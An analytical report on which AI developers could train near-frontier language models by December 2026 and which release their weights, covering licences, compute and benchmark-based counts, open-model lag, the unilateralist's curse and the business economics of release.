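# Which AI developers can train frontier models and which release the weights

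## Open weights, and why being able to train differs from being willing to release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Each weight sets how strongly one node in a network acts on another, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights, however, are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

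Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on computers it controls and sells access to the models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI let anyone download theirs. The organisations that can train a model near the best of its day (a *frontier* model) only partly overlap with those that give such models away. This overlap largely determines how soon people can use the abilities of the best models without a company supervising that use.

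### What a download gives

A customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can log the request, refuse it, close the account or replace the model. It can do none of this to someone who has the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta used the model on those machines to fix bugs and add features in a phone app, without an outside server. A company could easily afford this equipment, though it would be expensive for a household.

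Running the model locally keeps data private. Users can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on chosen examples, to handle a minority language or draft legal documents, for example. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models too (Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example), but only on the developer's terms. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's inner workings directly.

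People who can modify a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but a modest amount of further training can undo that. Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They add that many users will lack the skill or the motive, so the concern is the few who have both. Developers can partly address this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that filtering prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

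Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but they cannot delete copies on private disks or copies uploaded elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only post a new version and hope that people switch. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can correct the mistake by releasing it later, but it cannot undo a release.

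### Open weights, open source and closed access

People use "open source" loosely for anything they can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, keeps the terms apart, and the distinction is worth holding on to:

- An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use.
- An *open-source model* comes with the weights, the training code and enough about the data for others to study or rebuild it.
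- A *closed model* is reachable only through its developer's products or paid interface.

Open-source models in this sense are rare. Lambert's examples include OLMo, from the American nonprofit Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open source and found that none included the recipe for its data. This is a serious gap for scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but it hardly limits the spread of a capability, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and alter it.

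Weights come with a licence, which is broadly either permissive or custom. Permissive licences let people use, modify and resell the model as long as they keep the licence notice attached. The two common ones are the MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Apache 2.0, which covers Google's Gemma 4. Custom licences add conditions. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is free for most users, but it requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and very large products to display the model's name. Other custom licences forbid particular uses.

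A developer can change licence class from one version to the next. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under MIT in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 under a custom licence in August, while Google dropped the custom terms it had used for earlier Gemma models. Lambert does not count the custom licences as open source. He also notes that their naming conditions have largely not held in practice and that the courts have tested little of this. A licence affects what law-abiding companies do with the weights, but someone planning a crime will ignore it, so GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 belong in the same group when counting who spreads a capability.

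### Capacity and propensity

Two quantities matter most when comparing developers. *Capacity* is having the chips, money, staff and data to train a near-frontier model. *Propensity to release* is the probability that a developer with that capacity publishes the weights of a near-frontier model within a stated period. Both depend on what "near" means, so any count of developers has to fix a distance from the best public model, in months or in points on an index of ability.

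The ability to train a frontier model and the willingness to release its weights do not always go together. Ai2 publishes its weights, data and code, but lacks the chips and money of the largest companies. Other developers can train leading models but keep the weights closed. In a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 1 September 2026, reproduced by Mozilla, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The ranking reflects release decisions as of that date, and those decisions can change.

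Meta's approach to releasing weights changed quickly in 2026. For years the company had been the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported as the company's first model without open weights. In August it released the weights of a small related model, Muse Glimmer, and, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. It did so in October under the name Muse Spark Open, though the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) uses the older name. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it did not release.

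| Model | Date | Place in Meta's range | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Flagship at launch | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Small model, 30 billion weights | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Earlier large model, 816 billion weights | Open weights, custom licence |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Flagship | Closed |

Whether Meta releases its models depends on which model is meant, and the company's statements of principle don't settle the question. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In the same weeks, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models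 secret.

Releasing the weights of a *flagship*, a developer's most capable model at the time, is riskier than releasing those of a small or old model. The flagship is what the developer sells, so publishing it lets any cloud company sell the same model for less. It may also give the public an ability that no downloadable model had before. Releasing a small model does neither, and an old one has usually been in use behind a paid interface for months, giving its developer time to watch for problems.

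A large company's older, second-best model can still outperform a smaller company's best. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, and it may well count as near-frontier, depending on where one draws the line, even though Meta has since moved on to a newer model. A model's age within its product line is therefore only a rough guide to how close it is to the frontier. A better measure is the gap between it and the best public model on the day its weights are released, not the day they are promised. Meta released its weights about two months after promising them.

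### Five types of developer

Business model, ownership and country all plausibly affect propensity, so it helps to sort developers by them:

- Big technology firms outside China, which pay for AI out of other businesses. Google, Meta and Nvidia are examples.
- Venture-backed startups outside China, which grew on investors' money and have to earn it back from AI itself, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral.
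- Chinese labs, meaning companies of any size with headquarters in China: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu.
- State research institutes, which work with public money and often on public computers. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model this way and released the weights, data and code.
- Nonprofits, such as Ai2.

Many organisations fit two of these categories. This report classifies them by who has the final say over a release, and under which government. A startup owned by a larger firm counts as part of that firm, so Google DeepMind, which began as an independent London company, counts as Google. A minority stake doesn't change the classification, so Anthropic counts as a startup even though Amazon and Google have invested in it. Alibaba resembles Google in size and in selling cloud computing, but it counts as a Chinese lab because its access to chips and the rules on what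 it may publish both depend on its country. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but counts as a startup because it now raises capital and sells access like one.

The rule groups Alibaba with DeepSeek, which hides the commercial motives Alibaba shares with Google. Any comparison between types has to account for this.

### Why one release is enough

Suppose ten developers can train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and a government wants that ability to stay scarce. If nine keep their weights closed and the tenth releases its own, anyone with suitable hardware gains the ability, and the other nine have only delayed its spread. The number of capable developers with a real chance of releasing therefore matters more than the industry's average attitude, because even small chances add up. If each of the ten independently had a one-in-ten chance of releasing, the chance of at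 least one release would be about 65%.

This holds for a given level of ability, so releasing Muse Glimmer does not make Muse Wonder public. The arithmetic does not depend on whether release is good or bad, and someone who wants powerful models to be available to everyone can find the same number encouraging.

Good intentions do not remove the problem, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed with a simple model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents, all of whom want only the common good, can each take an action that affects everybody. Each acts if it estimates that the action's value is positive, and the estimates contain random errors that don't lean towards optimism. If the true value is −1, so that the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of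 the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. They propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each agent holds back enough to cancel the effect, for example by deferring to a majority vote among those able to act.

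AI developers fit this picture imperfectly. They read many of the same test results, so their errors are probably correlated, and ten developers may behave more like four or five independent ones. But they have commercial reasons to publish or withhold, which it leaves out. The value of a release also depends on what is already public. Once one developer has released a strong model, the next can say with some justification that a similar one adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small risks can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable by itself.

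Bostrom and colleagues concede that a historical test might go against their principle, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues more narrowly that agents who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from the unilateralist's curse, and that the flaw is not inherent in agents as such.

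The narrower point seems right, and the original paper contains a version of it. In one worked example, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, while four agents should each wait for an estimate above 1. A developer can apply that correction only if it knows roughly how many others face the same choice. The historical objection is weaker for releasing weights than for most of the cases it is based on, because the curse does more harm when nobody can undo the action.

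Weights can also spread without anyone deciding to release them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In October 2026, however, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two breaches. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders obtained datasets and other AI-related data. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) adds that these included incomplete weights of some customers' models, although the company's first notice did not mention any access to models.

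A theft of model weights reflects the security of the developer or its supplier, not the developer's willingness to release them. It may not make the model public, since the thief may prefer to keep the weights private. But a government that wants to keep an ability scarce has to worry about every organisation that stores the weights, including those that would never release them.

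## How many developers can train a near-frontier model

In early December 2026, three developers had a public model within three months of the leader, six had one within six months, and at least fifteen had one within twelve. None of the fifteen is a state research institute or a nonprofit. These counts come from comparing test scores. Counting developers by the computing power they have used gives a different, less useful list.

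### What a training run takes

Chips, and the money to pay for them, are the easiest part of capacity to measure. Researchers count computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, publishes estimates of the computing used to train some of them. The last two columns below are rough calculations from those estimates, assuming a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

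| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip rental | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 1,900 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $90 million | 21,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $700 million | 160,000 |

Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, and it has none for the closed models of early 2026. It inferred from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would cost about $50 million at these prices. The one outside check on this arithmetic is a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

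The rental bill covers one successful run and leaves out experiments, failed runs and salaries, so the full cost of developing a leading model is higher. Leading developers also reserve computing capacity years ahead. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an April 2026 deal in which Anthropic got access to up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips and pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Much of that spending will go to serving customers rather than training, but few organisations could sign such a contract.

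A company that already has the chips and money can assemble the staff fairly quickly. Amazon conceded in the same June article that its own models were behind. On 1 December it released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team behind it was eleven months old. Experienced people without Amazon's resources have had a harder time. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the best models from Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, at 25 and 26 on an index where the top five scored between 54 and 58.

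Data needs have grown too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training data per active weight (a weight the model uses for a given piece of text) rose about threefold a year in open-weight models from 2022 to 2025. It reached roughly 400 *tokens* (word fragments) per active weight, 20 times the ratio that a 2022 study found optimal. Developers can use a stronger model's answers as some of this training data, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic put guardrails against distillation on Claude Fable 5, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted at its launch.

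### Counting by compute

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk". To compile it, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for other developers' models that scored as well as models of known size.

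Some developers publish enough for a direct estimate of training compute, such as the number of weights and the amount of data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Many don't, and for most of those Epoch estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the line. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the curve gave 1.5 × 10²⁵. The method also fails for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computing while answering.

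By mid-2025 the list had 33 models from twelve developers, with another 22 models that Epoch thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The twelve developers include the oil company Saudi Aramco and the startup Inflection, neither of which is near the top today, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. This is a problem because Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index of ability, where two points is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and released the model less than six months after GPT-5.

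More models also pass a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated the size of the largest training run, which had been growing 4.6-fold a year, and assumed that each year's other models would be distributed below it as in the past. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

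These figures count models, and one developer may account for several. They are also a poor guide to who is near the frontier. In the same projection, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute (between 3 and 56 in the extreme scenarios), and the historical median is 3 a year. So the number of models above a fixed compute threshold may grow very fast while the number near the frontier grows slowly.

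Training compute does help compare earlier open models with closed ones. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 large-scale open models as of June 2024. Most had used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, much less than the largest closed models. Meta narrowed that gap a month later with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

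The compute gap persisted at the start of 2026. Epoch estimates that the leading open models of that winter, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Some later ones are probably larger. Alibaba's biggest open Qwen3.8 model has 95 billion active weights, and training takes about six operations per active weight per token. At 400 tokens per active weight, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would put it over Epoch's line but still far below Grok 4.

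It is less clear whether nearly half of large models are still downloadable. At the end of October 2026, about a third of the ranked entries on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* (28 of 83) had open weights. But the leaderboard lists many closed models several times, once for each setting of how long the model may think, so open-weight models make up a larger share of distinct models.

### Counting by test scores

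The alternative is to count the developers whose best model scores close to the leader's. Two organisations publish suitable scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests and gives more weight to the informative ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine tests across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each area a quarter of the weight.

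Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones, so scores are comparable only within a version. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 at its launch in June 2026 to 60 in July and 50 under the version introduced in September, although the model had not become worse.

This makes counts above a fixed score unreliable. In Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of developers with a model above 50 rose from two in early June to six by 17 July. All six were then within ten points of the leader. At the end of October, on a newer version of the index, only Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were within that range. Some of that change may come from harder tests spreading out the scores.

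The choice of test matters even more. On a set of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis rated Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, practically level with the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 1866. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports a separate test of senior engineers' judgement, on which the best Claude model scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%. Moonshot would count among the leaders on the first test but not on the second, which would also exclude Google and Meta, whose Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder scored 16.1%. Broad indexes average over these differences, so they are the better basis for counting developers, but they are a poor guide to any one dangerous ability.

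### How far open models trail

A gap in months is easier to interpret than one in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in months using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale made for comparing models over time. The gap is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

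Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so people waited 64 days for a downloadable model at that level. This is the model's lag at release. On 3 December it was still the best downloadable model, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. That gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better downloadable model.

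Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on that date, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached this level on 9 June, 175 days before Ergo's release and 177 days before 3 December. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95, with no obvious trend.

Epoch's averages are similar, at about three months in October 2025 and four months, or 8 ECI points, for January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months rather than four, but leading scores rise in jumps, so a small difference in score can correspond to a long or short lag. The lag for a single model is also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and the first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5,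 released three days after Kimi K2.6.

The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Epoch found that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was then the best open model at these skills.

These figures probably understate the true gap, for two reasons. First, developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more. Results from Amazon (2026) fit this. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 77.9 to 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, whose data Amazon kept out of training, Opus 5.5 won 85.3 to 58.6. Those tasks may differ in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

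The other reason is that these comparisons cover only public models. Closed developers have their models before launch (Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release, for instance), so they reached each score earlier than the public record shows. Raschka makes the same caveat. Open developers hold models back too. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when it was less than two months behind Fable 5.1. Unreleased models therefore widen the gap between what closed developers have and what the public can download, but they may widen the gap in capacity between developers by much less.

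### The capable developers in December 2026

The same look-back method also works for closed models and gives a list of developers. The table below shows the score of each developer's best model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at the end of October. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released better models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon), which the last column takes into account. Some lower-ranked developers may have done so too.

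| Developer | Type | Country | Best ranked model | Score, end of October | Behind the frontier on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | US | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Leader |
| OpenAI | Startup | US | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Under 3 months |
| Google | Big technology firm | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Under 3 months |
| Meta | Big technology firm | US | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 93 days |
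| Moonshot | Chinese lab | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 93 days |
| Amazon | Big technology firm | US | Ergo | Not yet released | 177 days |
| SpaceXAI | Startup | US | Grok 4.7 | 35 | About 6–8 months |
| Alibaba | Chinese lab | China | Qwen3.8 Max | 34 | About 6–8 months |
| DeepSeek | Chinese lab | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | About 7–10 months |
| Zhipu | Chinese lab | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | About 7–10 months |
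| Xiaomi | Chinese lab | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | About 7–10 months |
| Ant Group | Chinese lab | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 29 | About 7–10 months |
| MiniMax | Chinese lab | China | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 29 | About 7–10 months |
| StepFun | Chinese lab | China | Step 5 Preview | 29 | About 7–10 months |
| Mistral | Startup | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | About 7–10 months |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX. It appears here as a startup because investors funded its growth, but it is a borderline case because SpaceX has other businesses.

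The dates for Moonshot and Amazon come from Raschka. Meta's date is based on Muse Wonder Full matching Fable 5.1's score of 50. The leaderboard lists no price for Muse Wonder Full, and the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 43.

The lower rows are rougher estimates. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 25 on the same leaderboard, and the original Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI, a level that closed models first reached in February 2026. If the open version is at least as good as the original, any developer whose model scores 25 or more is at most about ten months behind. In Amazon's tests, GLM-5.3 performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was released in April. This suggests that models scoring in the low thirties are seven or eight months behind.

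| Maximum distance behind the frontier | Developers | Who the wider cutoff adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| 6 months | 6 | Meta, Moonshot, Amazon |
| 12 months | 15 | Seven Chinese labs, SpaceXAI, Mistral |

A two-day difference determines whether the three-month count is three or five, because Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and three months before 3 December is 3 September. Amazon is within the six-month limit by less than a week, and SpaceXAI and Alibaba could be on either side of it. Extending the limit from six months to twelve also raises the share of Chinese developers, from one of the nearest six to eight of the fifteen.

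Several others may belong in the twelve-month group. Tencent's Hy4 came just behind Gemini 4 Argon in Surge AI's engineering test, and ByteDance has the hardware, but neither company's current flagship had a score on the October leaderboard. Thinking Machines has improved since October. Its Inkling 2 Small beat GLM-5.3 on Amazon's private tasks, but not on the three public tests Amazon also reported. The best model from a public institution, K2 Horizon from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, scored 18 and is probably just outside the group. The leaderboard has no scores for models from the nonprofit Ai2 or the Swiss consortium.

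Rankings can also miss a capable developer between releases. Google was not among the six developers above 50 in July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh on 4 September. By the end of October it was first. It had ranked lower earlier because its newest model wasn't out yet.

Other companies may have the means to train a near-frontier model but haven't shown it. Nvidia makes the chips most of the others train on, yet its best model scored 14 in October. Microsoft is on Epoch's list of companies with enough hardware for large training runs but has no model in the roster. Amazon was in much the same position in June, and six months later it had the best open-weight model in the United States.

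## What a developer gains and loses by giving weights away

Amazon released Ergo's weights even though rival clouds can now sell the model too, while Google kept Gemini 4 Carbon closed. The choice depends on what a developer would gain and lose, and that differs between companies that already earn a lot from their models and those that don't.

### What a release can bring in

For a large company, the main gain is often higher sales of another product. Cloud computing is a *complement* of AI models, meaning that it sells better when models get cheaper, because anyone who downloads a large model still needs computers to run it. Google benefited in this way from TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building AI systems. TensorFlow worked especially easily with Google's own chips, which are central to its cloud business (Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). Amazon's cloud offers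 models from DeepSeek and Meta and makes them easy to connect to Amazon's other paid services.

Releasing weights can also build a developer's reputation before the model earns any money. DeepSeek's R1 made the company famous in January 2025 and sent share prices down. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1's fame did far exceed its use. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Chinese open-weight labs have to be seen keeping up with the frontier because their fundraising and adoption depend on it. Most releases get little attention, however. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that only the most successful open models get any adoption.

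Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open releases also help Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. This is plausible, but it is the employer's own account, and he gave no figures to support it.

Outsiders may improve the model for free. Many modified versions of Llama exist, and Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads by 2024. Lambert adds that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and their results influenced later models.

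A free model limits what rivals can charge for the same work. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models available at prices 70–90% below those of equally capable closed ones. How much revenue rivals lose depends on their own sales, so even a developer with almost no revenue can cause them large losses. The developer profits from this only if some of the rivals' customers switch to it, or if it was itself a customer of those rivals.

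### What a release costs

The developer's most direct loss is revenue from paid usage. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven outside companies, including Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI, already offered access to it. None of them had to recover the cost of training it, so they could charge less than Meta. Customers with enough hardware can also run the model themselves instead of paying for access.

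This hosting business is large. Cloutier and colleagues put Fireworks alone at more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface for developers at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size, because OpenAI's figure is five months older and excludes ChatGPT.

A developer that loses usage also loses the data from it. Interconnects expects closed developers to pull ahead on work where people use an AI agent directly, because they can train on how those sessions went. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* lists this loss among the disadvantages for Meta. Meta can recover some of the data by offering cheap access to customers who share theirs. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts the subsidy at $1.24 per million tokens and argues this is far cheaper than buying similar data from specialist companies. Venture capitalists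 benefit from such subsidies because the startups they fund pay less for AI.

A release also helps competitors. Meta could use the work that researchers did on Llama, but so could Chinese labs, and Alibaba's Qwen has since replaced Llama as the usual starting point for research. Developers have tried to limit this kind of help through licences, and those for Llama and Qwen1.5 barred users from training other language models on the models' outputs.

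Safety work and legal terms add to a developer's losses from releasing weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. A serious accident could cause a much larger loss, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

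### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a release moves 30% of a developer's paid usage to other hosts or to customers' own computers, and the developer makes a 50% margin on that usage. The yearly loss in profit is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of model revenue. Suppose also that the gains from release are worth $50 million a year to a developer of any size.

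| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Model revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Revenue that moves elsewhere | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Profit lost | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Gain from release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result | −$1.45 billion | +$35 million |

Only the follower releases its weights. If its revenue grows, it should stop releasing them once 15% of that revenue exceeds $50 million, which happens at about $333 million. This break-even point rises to $1 billion if only 10% of usage moves and falls to $167 million if 60% moves.

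The example leads to three predictions: leaders keep their best models closed, followers open theirs, and followers that succeed then close theirs. The first fits the market well, since Fortune reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

A list that Foster adapted, covering nine prominent open models released up to August 2025, gives some support to the second. Six were their developer's leading model, including those from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The other three, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, were older or lighter versions of a better model that the developer kept closed. Because the list contains only open models, it doesn't show how many followers released nothing.

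Licence terms give an early test of the third prediction, because a developer can tighten them long before it stops releasing weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it used the permissive MIT licence with one added condition requiring very large products to display the model's name. A year later, the Kimi K3 licence added the separate agreement for large resellers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted (Willison (2026)). Zhipu's move to custom terms also fits this pattern of tightening.

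Other developers have loosened their license terms. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5 came with custom restrictions in 2024, but Lambert's October lecture lists DeepSeek under MIT and Qwen under Apache 2.0. Both developers became much better known in between. One likely reason for the looser terms is competition among open models, since a company choosing between two similar models will often take the one with fewer conditions. A successful developer may want to charge for its models, but that is harder when it has many close rivals.

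### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that a firm's complementary businesses grow with the firm. Suppose the leader also has a cloud business with $200 billion in revenue. A release pays for itself if it raises the cloud's yearly profit by $1.45 billion, or 0.7% of the cloud's revenue. A startup that sells only AI has no such business to make up the loss. So the prediction that leaders will keep their weights closed applies best to leaders that depend on model sales.

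Even so, Google's behaviour shows that owning a cloud doesn't determine whether a developer releases its weights. Part of the reason may be that any cloud can host free weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open's weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the first day, so all three could compete for the extra hosting. A strong closed model available from only one or two clouds may bring those clouds more business than a free one would.

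The example also attributes the full 30% to the developer's own release. If a similar open model is already available, many of those customers can leave anyway. If 25 of the 30 percentage points would go regardless, the release moves only 5% of usage, which costs the leader $250 million instead of $1.5 billion and raises the break-even point to $2 billion. One release therefore reduces the revenue that the next developer loses by releasing a similar model. The developer of the world's best model benefits little from this, because no open model matches it yet.

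Third, the example understates the loss from release by assuming that the customers behind the remaining 70% of usage keep paying the old price. Those customers now have an alternative and can ask for a discount. If the leader cut its price by 10% to keep them, it would lose another $700 million.

### Cheap complements, from Spolsky to Llama

Lambert says large companies support open models because they want to "commoditize their complements", a phrase from "Strategy Letter V", a 2002 essay by the programmer and software executive Joel Spolsky. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complement falls, so Spolsky argued that a company should want many interchangeable suppliers competing to sell the complement cheaply. Microsoft benefited from licensing its operating system to any computer maker, because competition made computers cheap and every computer needed software. According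 to Spolsky, IBM paid programmers to write free software for a similar reason. It was turning into a consulting company, and free software would leave its clients more to spend on consultants.

Zuckerberg made the best-known case for giving away AI model weights in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, calls it one of the clearest explanations of Meta's releases. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model, because it had already had to build its phone apps under Apple's rules. If Llama became the standard, other companies would make tools and improvements that Meta could use in its own products.

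This argument is looser than Spolsky's. A company that runs a downloaded model on Amazon's computers pays Amazon, but downloading Llama does not lead a company to buy more advertising on Facebook. For Meta, the model was mainly an input that it wanted to get cheaply and on its own terms. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and a company could get much of it by using somebody else's open model. According to Fortune, the Llama years gave Meta influence while rivals captured more revenue by selling access.

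The argument also depends on Meta not selling model access, but Meta now sells it through its own interface. Futurum Group, a technology analyst firm, thinks publishing Muse Glimmer cost Meta almost nothing, because such a small model would not have won much paid business against Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. This reasoning does not apply to Muse Wonder, which competes with the best closed models.

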